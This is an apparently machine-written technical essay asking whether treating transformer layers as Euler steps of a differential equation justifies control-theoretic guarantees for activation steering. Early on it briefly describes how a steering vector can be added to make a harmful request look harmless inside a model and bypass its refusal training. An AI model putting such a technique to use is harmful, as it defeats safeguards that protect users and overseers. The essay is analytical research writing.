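# Does the continuous-time view of transformer layers support control-theoretic claims about activation steering?

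## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Activation steering methods change how a large language model behaves while it runs. They leave the model's weights unchanged and alter the numbers that pass between its layers, most often by adding a fixed vector to them. Researchers have used steering to make models less toxic or more truthful, and also to break their safety training. A growing number of researchers treat steering as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of driving a system to a target and holding it there. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) write that work linking the two fields began to accelerate in 2023.

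Control theory is attractive for steering language models because its theorems can guarantee that a system settles at its target despite disturbances, or never leaves a safe region. Many of these theorems concern systems that change smoothly in time according to a differential equation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, instead has a stack of separate layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds something to its input, as does each step of the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. The claim at issue is that, because of this resemblance, guarantees for differential equations also apply to steered language models.

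### Layers, steering vectors and Euler steps

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads a rescaled copy of it and adds its own output, so that the two updates, as Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write them, are

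y = x + Attention(Norm(x)), and then x′ = y + FeedForward(Norm(y)).

The layer map is the function that takes x to x′. Suppose a token's vector has only two entries, (1.0, 2.0). Attention adds (0.3, −0.5), which gives (1.3, 1.5), and the feed-forward block adds (−0.1, 0.4), which gives (1.2, 1.9). In total, the layer adds f(x) = (0.2, −0.1). In a real model the vector has thousands of entries. Attention also mixes tokens, so the layer map strictly takes the vectors of all the tokens as input.

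Steering requires a direction, commonly found by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaging the activations at some layer over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. If the average is (2.0, 1.0) on harmless requests and (1.0, 1.5) on harmful ones, subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (1.0, −0.5). Adding it at strength 0.4 moves the activation above from (1.2, 1.9) to (1.6, 1.7), and the next layer works on the altered vector. An attacker can add this vector on a harmful request to make it look harmless inside the model, which then answers a request it would have refused. The later layers may amplify or shrink the change, and a theory of how disturbances travel through a system would help predict which.

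A differential equation gives the rate at which a state changes, for every possible state. In dx/dt = −x, the rate is minus the current value, so a state that starts at 1 decays smoothly to about 0.368 after one unit of time. A computer can approximate the solution with Euler steps, each of which adds step size × rate of change to the old state. One step of size 1 takes the state from 1 to 0, which is far from 0.368. Two steps of size 0.5 take it to 0.5 and then 0.25. Ten steps of size 0.1 end at 0.349, and still smaller steps can get as close to 0.368 as needed.

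With a step size of 1, the Euler step is x + (rate of change at x), and the residual update is x + f(x). The two are the same if f is the rate of change, and this is the only formal resemblance. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states it for residual networks in general, with a step size of 1. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) applies the same view to transformers, using a parallel solver for differential equations to spread the layers over many devices.

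But any sequence of states can be written as a series of Euler steps. For example, the sequence 5, −3, 40 has differences of −8 and 43, so it consists of two Euler steps of size 1 with those rates of change. Any function g can also be written as an Euler step, since g(x) = x + (g(x) − x). Nguyen and colleagues use this identity to get from layers to continuous time. They replace the layer number with a time t, take the layer's output minus its input as the rate of change, and observe that one Euler step gives the layer map back. The algebra is correct, but it would work equally well for a network with no residual connections. The form also doesn't fix the step size. An update of 0.2 could be one step of size 1 at a rate of 0.2, or one step of size 0.01 at a rate of 20.

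The equation is informative about the network only if it has a solution that stays near the network's states from layer to layer. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give a small example of how this can fail. They trained 300-layer residual networks on single numbers. The network that learned x²/2 moved its inputs along smooth paths that never met, while the one that learned −x²/2 moved them along jagged paths that crossed. Solutions of a well-behaved differential equation in one dimension cannot cross, because two solutions that meet are identical from then on. The crossing paths therefore cannot all be solutions of such an equation, even though both networks have the Euler form.

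### How the reading arose

According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), researchers noticed in the 1980s that backpropagation, the standard method for computing how to adjust a network's weights, closely matches the equations of optimal control. That link used only discrete steps. The continuous-time view came with residual networks, which engineers had introduced because very deep networks without skip connections were hard to train. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* credits the mathematician Weinan E with first treating residual networks as discretized differential equations, in 2017.

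Within months, Haber and Ruthotto (2017) made a claim about guarantees in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*: "the stability of the network corresponds to the stability of its underlying ODE" (ordinary differential equation). They illustrated it with three ten-layer toy networks acting on points in the plane. One choice of weights sent two nearby points off in opposite directions. Another collapsed all points towards the origin, which is stable but destroys the information that a classifier needs. A third rotated the points and preserved the distances between them.

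Haber and Ruthotto designed their networks to be stable, rather than finding that an ordinary trained network was. They put an explicit step size into the update (0.1 in the toy networks), required it to be small enough, and required the weights to change slowly from layer to layer. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) also used the continuous-time view to design networks with stable forward passes. A designer can impose such conditions, but someone steering a finished network has to check whether they hold.

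Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) popularized the idea in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They wrote that residual updates "can be seen as" an Euler discretization. Adding layers and shrinking the steps leads, in the limit, to a differential equation, which they used as a new kind of model, the neural ODE, where a solver replaces the stack of layers. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they replaced six residual blocks with a solver. The resulting network had about a third as many parameters as the residual network and performed about as well, with a test error of 0.42% against 0.41%. This shows that a network trained as a differential equation can match a small residual network, but not whether a residual network trained in the usual way is close to a differential equation.

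In 2019, Lu and colleagues applied the Euler view to transformers, and in 2023 Geshkovski and colleagues modelled attention as a set of interacting particles that gather into clusters with depth. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites both as background for treating a forward pass as a path through activation space. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) instead describes transformers built on a differential equation, which learn a continuous flow and a control signal together during training. It contrasts this with steering, which looks for useful directions in an existing model. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues are generally enthusiastic about the connection between existing transformers and differential equations, but they say only that "it is conceivable" that the network discretizes such an equation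 if the weights that scale the updates are small.

### Three meanings of time

Papers on steering use t for at least three different things, so readers can easily mistake a guarantee in one for a guarantee in another.

One way to define time is by depth. In *LiSeCo* (2024), a method that keeps activations inside a chosen set, t is the layer index and each forward pass is one trajectory. Nguyen and colleagues' controller also runs across layers. The trajectory is short and ends when the model has computed its next-token prediction.

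Time can also represent the strength of steering at a single layer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *ODESTEER* that adding T times a steering vector to an activation is one Euler step of size T, and they replace that step with many small ones. In the example above, one could add 0.1 × (1.0, −0.5) four times instead of 0.4 × (1.0, −0.5) once. The result is identical if the vector is constant, but differs if the direction depends on the activation and one recomputes it after each small step. All the steps take place at one layer, and they follow a differential equation that the method's designers chose.

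Then there is the course of the generated text, in which each tick is a new token. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) models a language model this way, as a discrete-time system with randomness, since the next token is a random draw. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) lists what separates such a system from a differential equation: tokens are discrete, so is time, and the state grows with every token, whereas the state of a differential equation keeps a fixed size. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) avoids the growing state by tracking only the latest token's activation at one layer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use feedback to decide at which tokens to steer, and prove their controller stable for a linear model of how the text responds from one token to the next. (Sander and colleagues need yet another clock,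 for the progress of training, and keep it strictly apart from depth.)

The claim "once the activation is in the safe region, it stays there" could mean that pushing harder at the same layer will not drive the activation out again, that the remaining layers will not carry it out, or that it will remain inside for the rest of the answer. The neural ODE view describes depth, so it bears only on the second reading, which concerns the path of the residual stream through the layers. A guarantee about steering strength uses a differential equation that the steering method defines, whether or not the network itself resembles one. The resemblance between a layer and an Euler step is irrelevant to a guarantee about successive tokens, because the model randomly samples a token from the vocabulary between one forward pass and the next.

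### The transfer argument

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues give a practical reason for working in continuous time: its control theory is much further developed than the discrete counterpart, and its results are often more intuitive. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that most work joining control theory to language models treats the models as discrete systems. They argue that researchers should nevertheless interpret this work through continuous systems, because discrete systems often arise as approximations of continuous ones and many control methods began in continuous time. But a given trained transformer may not be such an approximation. Moving from the resemblance between transformer layers and a continuous system to a guarantee about a steered model requires five premises.

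1. **The trained network stays close to a differential equation.** For the inputs that matter, some equation must have a solution that passes near the network's activations at layer after layer. A stronger version concerns a continuous-depth limit, a single equation that a family of networks approaches as layers are added. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves such a limit for transformers whose weights themselves settle towards a limiting function of depth; without that assumption, the calculation ties each network only to an equation of its own.

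2. **That equation has the stability property.** The property may be contraction, in which any two trajectories draw together over time. It may be input-to-state stability, in which bounded disturbances cause bounded errors and the effect of the starting error fades. Or it may be forward invariance, in which a trajectory inside a region never leaves it. A differential equation need not have any of these.

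3. **The property survives the return to a few dozen discrete layers.** Solutions of dx/dt = −3x shrink towards zero. Euler steps of size 1 on the same equation, starting from 1, give −2, 4 and −8.

4. **The steering input is of the kind the theorem allows.** A theorem may cover only small inputs, or only corrections that the controller computes from the state it measures (closed loop), while many steering methods add a vector fixed in advance (open loop).

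5. **The controlled quantity in activation space determines the behaviour wanted.** Control theory can at best hold an activation at a target value, or setpoint, such as a certain score along a "toxicity" direction. The user cares about toxic text.

If all five hold, the steered model behaves as the theorem guarantees. If any one fails, the theorem is still true of the equation but no longer guarantees how the model behaves, though the steering may still work well in practice.

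### The discrete route

Layers are already discrete steps, so one can also apply control theory to them directly. The system is then xₖ₊₁ = φₖ(xₖ) + uₖ, where φₖ is the map of layer k and uₖ is whatever the controller adds after it. This discrete-time version covers some layer maps that a differential equation of the same dimension cannot produce. For example, a one-dimensional map that multiplies its input by −0.5 is stable in discrete time because the multiplier's absolute value is less than 1, so any error halves at every layer. No one-dimensional differential equation can produce this map, because it makes positive inputs negative and negative inputs positive, and their paths would have to cross.

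This route does not need premises 1 and 3, because it does not replace the network with an equation and so does not have to show that results about the equation also hold for the network. It still needs premises 4 and 5, and the stability property must now hold for the layer maps themselves. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) take this route in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, using a classical method for linear systems. Near a reference activation, they replace each layer map with its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, which describes how a small change in the input changes the output. For planning, they track only the last token's vector and ignore the feedback from each generated token to the next. Their controller therefore also depends on an approximation, that each layer map is nearly linear around the activations that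 actually occur, but one can check this layer by layer on a trained model.

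## What makes a residual network close to a differential equation

A residual network with N layers stays close to a differential equation if two conditions hold. First, each update must have a size of about 1/N, so that adding layers makes each step smaller while the total change to the residual stream stays moderate. Second, neighbouring layers must compute similar functions, so that the rate of change varies smoothly with depth. A standard transformer's update, x + f(x), does not guarantee either condition.

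Sander and colleagues include the step size in the update: xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1/N) f(xₙ, θₙ), where θₙ stands for the weights of layer n. Depth then runs from time 0 to time 1 in steps of 1/N. The 1/N factor did not reduce the accuracy of a 101-layer image classifier, which reached 77.9% on ImageNet with it and 77.8% without it. But the factor keeps the updates small only if training does not enlarge f to compensate.

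### The error bound

To compare the network with an equation, one chooses a rate of change F(x, s) for every depth s between 0 and 1 that agrees with layer n's function at s = n/N. The equation dx/ds = F(x, s) starts from the same input as the network. Sander and colleagues prove that, after any number n of layers,

distance between xₙ and x(n/N) ≤ (e^L − 1)/(2NL) × C_N.

Here xₙ is the network's activation and x(n/N) is the solution at the matching time. L is the Lipschitz constant of F in x, which means that the rates of change at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. The expression ∂F/∂s + (∂F/∂x)F is the solution's acceleration, and C_N is its largest size over the region that contains the solution. The first term comes from differences between layers, and the second comes from the state moving to a place where the same layer acts differently.

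An Euler step follows a straight line while the solution curves, so each step adds an error of at most C_N/(2N²), half the acceleration times the step size squared. Over N steps these errors add up to at most C_N/(2N), which is the whole bound if L is 0. Otherwise, each layer can amplify earlier errors by a factor of up to 1 + L/N, and summing the amplified errors multiplies the bound by (e^L − 1)/L.

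That exponential soon makes the bound useless. In a network of 32 layers whose updates each have a Lipschitz constant of 0.3, each update is f/32, so f has a constant of 32 × 0.3 = 9.6. Since e^9.6 is about 14,800, the bound is about 24 × C_N. If every update also has length 0.1 and all layers compute the same function, which favours the equation, the rate of change has length 3.2 and C_N can reach 9.6 × 3.2, or about 31. The bound is then about 740, although 32 updates of length 0.1 can move the activation by at most 3.2. Replacing e^9.6 with the exact growth factor, 1.3³² ≈ 4,400, still gives about 220. With Lipschitz constants of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the original formula gives 0.08, which would be a useful guarantee.

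The network may be close to the equation even if the bound is loose, because L describes the worst state and direction, and the errors that actually occur may grow much less. But applying a guarantee about the equation to the network requires a bound, and at 0.3 per layer this one is too loose to be useful.

Differences between layers affect the bound through ∂F/∂s. If F changes linearly from one layer's function to the next over a time of 1/N, ∂F/∂s equals N times the difference between them. If that difference stays fixed as layers are added, C_N grows in proportion to N and cancels the N in the denominator, so adding layers no longer tightens the bound. In the 32-layer example, a difference of 0.1 between neighbouring updates would add 1.6, half the length of the whole path, to the bound even with L = 0.

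Sander and colleagues give an example in which bounded weights are not enough to bring a residual network close to a differential equation. The weights θ alternate between 1 and −1, and each of the N layers adds θ²/N to its input. Since θ² is always 1, a network that starts at 0 ends at 1. A differential equation that interpolates linearly between the weights ends at 1/3, because θ² averages 1/3 as θ moves between 1 and −1. The gap of 2/3 remains at any depth.

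The example is less damaging than it looks, however. Since 1 and −1 have the same square, all the layers compute the same function, and dx/ds = 1 reproduces the network exactly. The gap comes from interpolating the weights instead of the functions. (Interpolating functions can fail too. If layer n's f is the constant n, network and equation end 1/2 apart, but there the last updates have a size of almost 1, which breaks the size condition.)

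Instead of interpolating between layers, the equation can follow each layer's function for 1/N of the time and then switch abruptly to the next. The ∂F/∂s term then disappears, and small updates are enough to keep the network close to the equation. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* uses this approach to match each network to its own equation, with an error of order 1/N. A control theorem could apply to such an equation if it allows arbitrary jumps in the rate of change, but not if it assumes a fixed or slowly varying rate. Smoothness therefore affects which theorems apply as well as whether a limit exists.

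### Why solutions cannot cross or merge

If F has a finite Lipschitz constant, exactly one solution passes through each state at each time, and it extends both backwards and forwards. Two activations that reached the same state at the same depth would therefore have started at the same point, so activations that start at different points can come very close but never merge. In one dimension, this prevents paths from crossing, but in higher dimensions they can go around each other.

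A residual layer can merge two states or, in one dimension, swap their order, which the flow of a differential equation with unique solutions cannot do. For example, the update −x sends every input to 0, and the update −1.5x multiplies every input by −0.5. Merging or swapping states this way requires an update with a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. If the constant is 0.3, the layer preserves at least 70% of the distance between any two states, and in one dimension it also preserves their order.

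This explains why paths crossed in only one of Sander and colleagues' two 300-layer networks. x²/2 preserves the order of positive inputs, whereas −x²/2 reverses it, so the paths must cross. At any layer where two paths cross, their updates must differ by at least as much as their inputs to that layer. In a good discretization with 300 steps, the updates would differ by only a small fraction of that amount.

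### Random weights and smooth weights

Engineers usually draw each layer's starting weights independently at random, so neighbouring layers start out unrelated. Their updates then partly cancel, so each update should have length about 1/√N rather than 1/N, where N is the number of layers. If 100 layers each add a vector of length 0.01 in the same direction, the total has length 1. If the directions are independent, the total has length only about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. Each update must have length 0.1, or 1/√100, to bring the total to about 1.

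Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, prove this for networks at the start of training. They put a factor 1/N^β in front of independent random updates. As N grows, the output becomes equal to the input if β is above 1/2, and explodes if β is below 1/2. Only β = 1/2 gives a change of moderate size. For their simplest network, the limit is the stochastic differential equation

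dH = √(2/d) σ(H) dB,

where H is the activation, d its number of entries and σ the network's activation function. B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movement over one stretch of time tells nothing about its movement over the next. The average distance between network and solution is of order 1/√N. The randomness comes from the weights alone, so a given network has one fixed path B for all its inputs. But that path is so jagged that it has no rate of change at any depth, and theorems about dx/ds = F(x, s) do not apply to it.

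A residual network approaches an ordinary differential equation if its weights are samples of a smooth function of depth and the factor is 1/N. Neighbouring updates are then nearly equal and add up, and the gap between the network and the equation is of order 1/N. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues also tried weights of intermediate roughness in 1,000-layer networks. The value of β that separated networks whose output equals their input from those whose output explodes rose steadily from 1/2 for independent weights to 1 for smooth ones.

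So the exponent and the smoothness of the weights have to match. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) shows that a deep network can approach an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one or neither, and that trained networks with different activation functions fall into different regimes. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) and *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) study the 1/√N limit for transformers, but with random, untrained weights.

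### Whether training keeps neighbouring layers similar

Neighbouring layers that start with similar weights should stay similar during training. Backpropagation computes the correction to each layer's weights from the activation entering the layer and the error signal coming back from the output. When each layer changes the activation only slightly, neighbouring layers receive almost the same activation and error signal, and therefore almost the same corrections.

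Sander and colleagues prove this for linear networks, in which layer n adds θₙx/N for some matrix θₙ. They assume that every matrix starts with norm at most 1/4, that neighbouring matrices start within a constant times 1/N of each other, and that the starting loss is small. They train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Neighbouring matrices then stay within a constant times 1/N of each other however long training lasts. If the starting weights also approach a smooth function of depth as N grows, the trained weights do too, and the network approaches a single differential equation with an error of order 1/N.

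The condition on the loss is strict. For data with identity covariance, the matrix the whole network computes must start within about 0.04 of the best possible one. A linear network is also very limited, because it only multiplies its input by one matrix, however deep it is.

Marion, Wu and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear networks in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* (2023). Their blocks resemble a transformer's feed-forward blocks, with a factor of 1/N and a smooth activation function. In each block, one matrix starts at zero and the other starts as a random matrix shared by all layers. If training clips large gradients and stops at time T, the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most K/N, and the network approaches a differential equation as N grows. K grows exponentially with T in the proof, but the differences grew far more slowly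 in their experiments.

The result for unlimited training time also requires small target outputs, enough depth, and blocks whose width is at least proportional to the number of training examples. A language model with a width in the thousands, trained on billions of examples, cannot meet the width condition. The theorem for finite training time extends to other residual networks, including a transformer modified so that its attention has a finite Lipschitz constant.

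The larger mismatch is in the starting weights. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, describe independent random weights as common practice. In an image-classification test by Marion, Wu and colleagues, networks with a smooth activation function kept smooth weights and reached 79.9% accuracy if their layers started identical, while an independent start gave irregular weights and 85.7% accuracy. Gibson and Reisinger also say that AdamW dominates the training of leading language models. This optimizer rescales each weight's correction and shrinks the weights a little at every step.

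### Limits that start from independent weights

These results seem to rule out an ordinary differential equation for networks that start from independent weights. With a factor of 1/√N, such networks start close to a stochastic differential equation, and with 1/N they initially return their input unchanged. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that training changes the 1/N case.

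He treats each block as an average over M units, which are neurons in a feed-forward block and heads in an attention block. At the start, the random outputs of the units cancel. Gradient descent then moves the weights of every unit by an amount that does not shrink with depth, provided that the learning rate grows in proportion to NM. All the units respond to the same data and error signals, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. As N grows, the activation follows

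dx/ds = E[g(x, Z(s))],

where g(x, z) is the output of a unit with weights z, Z(s) is a random draw from the weights at depth s, and E is the average over such draws. Chizat calls this a Neural Mean ODE. The individual weights of neighbouring layers can remain quite different, as long as their distribution changes smoothly with depth. The same averaging deals with the alternation of attention and feed-forward blocks, which never compute similar functions: a small step along one followed by a small step along the other amounts to a double step along their average.

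For a residual network with N layers of M units each, the error in approximating it by a differential equation after a fixed number of training steps is at most a constant times 1/N + 1/√(NM). The 1/N term is the usual Euler error, and the 1/√(NM) term comes from replacing an average with a sample of NM random units. Adding layers therefore shrinks the bound towards zero, even with one unit per layer. In a toy experiment with ten training examples, the formula 0.15/N + 0.22/√(NM) fitted the errors well, which would give an error of 0.044 for 32 layers of one unit each.

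Real models have long vectors, and when each vector has D entries, the sampling term for feed-forward blocks becomes √(D/(NM)). For a model with 32 layers, D = 4,096 and feed-forward blocks four times as wide, this is about 0.09, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The theorem is less informative about attention, because a model with 32 heads per layer has only 1,024 heads to average over, and the effect of D on attention blocks is included in the theorem's constant instead of being stated separately.

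Two later papers let D grow along with N and M. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) adds an error term of 1/√D. With the best choice of shape, the total error bound shrinks as the inverse sixth root of the number of parameters, so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) shows that training in this limit is again ordinary gradient descent on a Mean ODE, whose starting weights are Gaussian. It also removes an earlier requirement that D grow no faster than M, using an argument that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found in one prompt.

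Gibson and Reisinger prove a limit for transformers themselves, trained with AdamW from independent initial weights. With N layers and H heads per layer, their error bound is a constant times 1/N + 1/(N^(1/3) √H), or about 0.09 times the constant for 32 layers of 32 heads. The constant does not grow with the number of tokens. The bound holds simultaneously for all inputs up to a given size, including inputs not seen in training. This is useful for steering, which can push activations to values that ordinary text does not produce.

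But their transformer has only attention blocks, no normalization, and an explicit factor of 1/(NH) on the updates. It also lacks the causal mask, which in text-generating models stops each token from drawing on later ones, so Gibson and Reisinger relate their result to image models and to BERT-style language models, which read a whole text at once. The *Adjoint-Sensitivity* paper includes the mask, but it assumes that the weights approach a limit and does not derive this from training. Neither theorem covers a standard text-generating model.

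### Scaling rules for depth

The limits for independently initialized networks depend on the learning rate and on the factor in front of the updates. Engineers want to choose both so that the best learning rate for a shallow model also works for a deep one, where a search would take far more compute. Depth-μP scales updates by 1/√N, while CompleteP scales them by 1/N and adjusts the learning rate so that no layer stops learning as depth grows. Chizat's analysis gives a reason to prefer CompleteP. Under Depth-μP, the random starting weights dominate so strongly that each block responds almost linearly to changes in its own weights, which limits what it can learn.

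Experiments on transformers mostly favour the 1/N rule. In GPT-2-style models, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that the best learning rate remains stable under CompleteP-style scaling but drifts under Depth-μP-style scaling. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that the 1/N rule works with every optimizer it tests and gives a lower loss than using no depth factor.

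*Loop-μP* (2026) separates the effect of repeating layers from that of adding new ones. It trains transformers that run the same stack of layers one, two, four or eight times. Only a factor of one over the number of loops kept the best learning rate fixed, and it also gave the lowest loss. When the number of distinct layers rose from 12 to 48, the learning rate had to fall as one over the square root of that number. The loop result fits the arithmetic of random and aligned updates, since repeated layers push in related directions and their updates add up.

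A model trained with the 1/N rule is the best candidate for following an ordinary differential equation, but a stable learning rate is weak evidence that it does. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports that, with its own optimizer, the best learning rate stayed near 1/4 under every residual scaling it tried. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), a depth correction in the style of Depth-μP made the best learning rate drift, probably because that architecture learns its update multipliers and the designer sets only their starting values.

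*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on one set of small images, the best learning rate scaled as depth to the power −1.44 in residual networks and −1.34 in plain networks, which have no residual connections. Plain networks do not have the form of an Euler step, so we can't infer from a depth law for the learning rate whether a network's activations follow a differential equation.

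## Evidence from trained networks on weights and depth

The limit theorems assume that updates shrink as depth grows and, in their simplest form, that neighbouring layers compute similar functions. Researchers have looked for both properties in trained networks, first in small networks that they could make extremely deep and then in language models, where they could remove or reorder layers.

### Weights in networks of up to 10,321 layers

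Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, made the first systematic test. They trained residual networks at many depths and tracked how the weights changed as depth grew. Each layer has the form

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + δₖ σ(Aₖhₖ + bₖ),

where σ is the activation function and training sets the matrix Aₖ, the vector bₖ and the number δₖ. One version used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, with a single δ for all layers. The other used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, with a separate δₖ for each layer. Nothing in the training explicitly pushed neighbouring layers towards similar weights.

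Both tasks were tiny. In one, networks of up to 10,321 layers learned a synthetic function of ten numbers from 1,024 examples. In the other, networks of up to 942 layers classified handwritten digits, each compressed to 25 numbers. Most of the networks did well once they had about 15 layers, so nearly all of the depth beyond that was unnecessary.

To tell a smooth trend from noise, Cohen and colleagues split the weights of an N-layer network into two parts:

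Aₖ = N^(−β) Ā(k/N) + [W((k+1)/N) − W(k/N)].

The trend Ā is a continuous function of depth. W is a path that may be as jagged as Brownian motion, and each layer's noise is one increment of it. Summing the weights over all N layers largely cancels the noise, while the trend's contribution grows like N^(1−β), so the growth of the sum gives an estimate of β. Multiplying the weights by N^β then removes their overall shrinkage as N grows. If the differences between neighbouring layers still vanish after this rescaling, the rescaled weights follow a continuous curve.

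The tanh networks passed this test. δ fell as N^(−0.7), and the weights fell as N^(−0.2) on the digits and N^(−0.3) on the synthetic task. (Cont and colleagues give the two weight exponents with the tasks swapped.) The rescaled differences between neighbours fell as 1/√N, and removing the noise from the weights did not change the loss.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that if both exponents are positive and add up to 1, the activation in the limit follows dH/dt = ĀH + b̄, which, unlike the usual neural ODE, is linear apart from a constant term. This is because the input to tanh shrinks as the network gets deeper, and tanh is almost linear near zero. But the input shrinks very slowly, and at 32 layers N^(−0.2) is still 0.5, so the linear limit is a poor guide to networks of ordinary depth.

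The ReLU networks failed the test. The trend in |δₖ|Aₖ fell like N^(−0.8) or N^(−0.9), but the rescaled differences between neighbouring layers grew with depth, and the sign of δₖ flipped repeatedly from layer to layer. The sum of the squared weights stayed bounded, as it would for a random walk, which points to a stochastic differential equation. Removing the irregular part of the weights raised the training loss about tenfold, so that part held some of what the network had learned.

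The team also trained convolutional networks on small photographs, at depths of 8 to 121, and found yet another pattern. The largest weights hardly shrank with depth, and the pattern suggested that a limited number of large weights account for much of the network's computation. Such a network has neither kind of continuous limit.

Networks with irregular weights may still follow an ordinary differential equation, because Chizat's Mean ODE averages over the weights. But that averaging works only if each update shrinks like 1/N. In the ReLU networks, the differences between neighbouring layers shrank only about as fast as 1/√N, which is too slow for the noise to average out. It is hard to judge how far this carries over to transformers, because these networks had no attention or normalization.

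### Running a ResNet-101 backwards

One can follow the solution of a differential equation backwards as well as forwards. Sander and colleagues tried to do the same with residual networks, recovering each activation from the next one by subtracting the layer's update:

xₙ ≈ xₙ₊₁ − (1/N) f(xₙ₊₁, θₙ).

The reconstructed input is only approximate, because f is applied to the layer's output instead of its input. If the error is small, training doesn't have to keep every activation in memory. But when Sander and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, training failed, even though they used the reconstruction in only one 23-block stage.

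For example, if each of 23 blocks adds 0.3 times its input, the forward pass multiplies the value by 1.3 at each block and the backward pass multiplies it by 0.7. The reconstruction ends at (1.3 × 0.7)²³, or about 11%, of the original value. With updates of 0.03 times the input, it ends at about 98%.

The failed reconstruction is evidence that the updates are too large, or too sensitive to their inputs, for 23 steps. It does not show whether neighbouring blocks are similar, because Sander and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error is of order 1/N whenever the functions f are bounded and have bounded Lipschitz constants, however much they differ from layer to layer. For the same reason, a successful reconstruction would not show that a network follows a smooth equation.

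The method did work on networks prepared for it. Sander and colleagues first trained an ImageNet classifier in which the eight blocks of each stage shared their weights. They then copied those weights into 100 blocks per stage, let the copies diverge, and fine-tuned the network using reconstructed activations. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.1%, still below the 77.8% of an ordinary ResNet-101.

### What extra layers do in language models

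*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti et al., 2026) compares three accounts of why deeper language models perform better. In *compositional assembly*, later layers build on the results of earlier ones, so a deeper model can reach higher levels of abstraction. In *procedural assembly*, which is the neural ODE view, the layers approximate one smooth computation, and a deeper model divides it into finer steps. In *ensemble averaging*, many layers make similar but noisy corrections, and a deeper model averages out more of the noise.

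Procedural assembly and ensemble averaging predict different curves of loss against depth. Both predictions assume that the extra loss is proportional to the squared error in the final activation, which is true near a minimum of the loss.

- **Procedural assembly:** an Euler step of size 1/N has an error of order 1/N². If the errors of N layers are independent, they add up to √N × 1/N² = N^(−3/2), so the extra loss falls like 1/N³. (If all the errors point the same way, it falls like 1/N².)
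- **Ensemble averaging:** each layer supplies 1/N of the total change, with a relative error that does not shrink with depth. The errors add up to √N × 1/N = 1/√N, so the extra loss falls like 1/N.

Doubling the depth would therefore divide this part of the loss by eight under procedural assembly and by two under ensemble averaging. Compositional assembly gives no general law for how the loss falls with depth, because the gain from another level of abstraction depends on the data. It predicts, however, that the activations of easy inputs stop changing in early layers.

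Liu and colleagues looked for such early stopping by running two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers. For 99.6% of the tokens, the middle layers each turned the residual stream by around 26 degrees. The other 0.4% changed little in the middle layers, but they were mostly the first tokens of documents, not especially easy ones. In deeper Pythia models, the average angle per middle layer fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This pattern counts against compositional assembly but fits both of the other accounts. The first and last layers turned the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees in models of every depth, so neither resembles a small step.

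To measure the effect on loss, the team used 203 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which vary in width, depth and amount of training data. They fitted

loss = a/width^p + b/depth^q + c/data^r + constant,

and found a depth exponent q of 1.2 ± 0.3. When they left the first and last layers out of the depth, it was 1.1 ± 0.2. Both values are close to the 1 that ensemble averaging predicts and far from 3.

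A further experiment tested the predictions on small residual networks without attention. Student networks of 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate a 128-layer "teacher". When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so that its computation was smooth, the exponent reached about 3 after enough training. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, it stayed near 1. Replacing the students' Euler-like steps with a more accurate kind raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher and made no difference for the random one. These results are good evidence that the exponent can distinguish the two accounts in a fully trained network.

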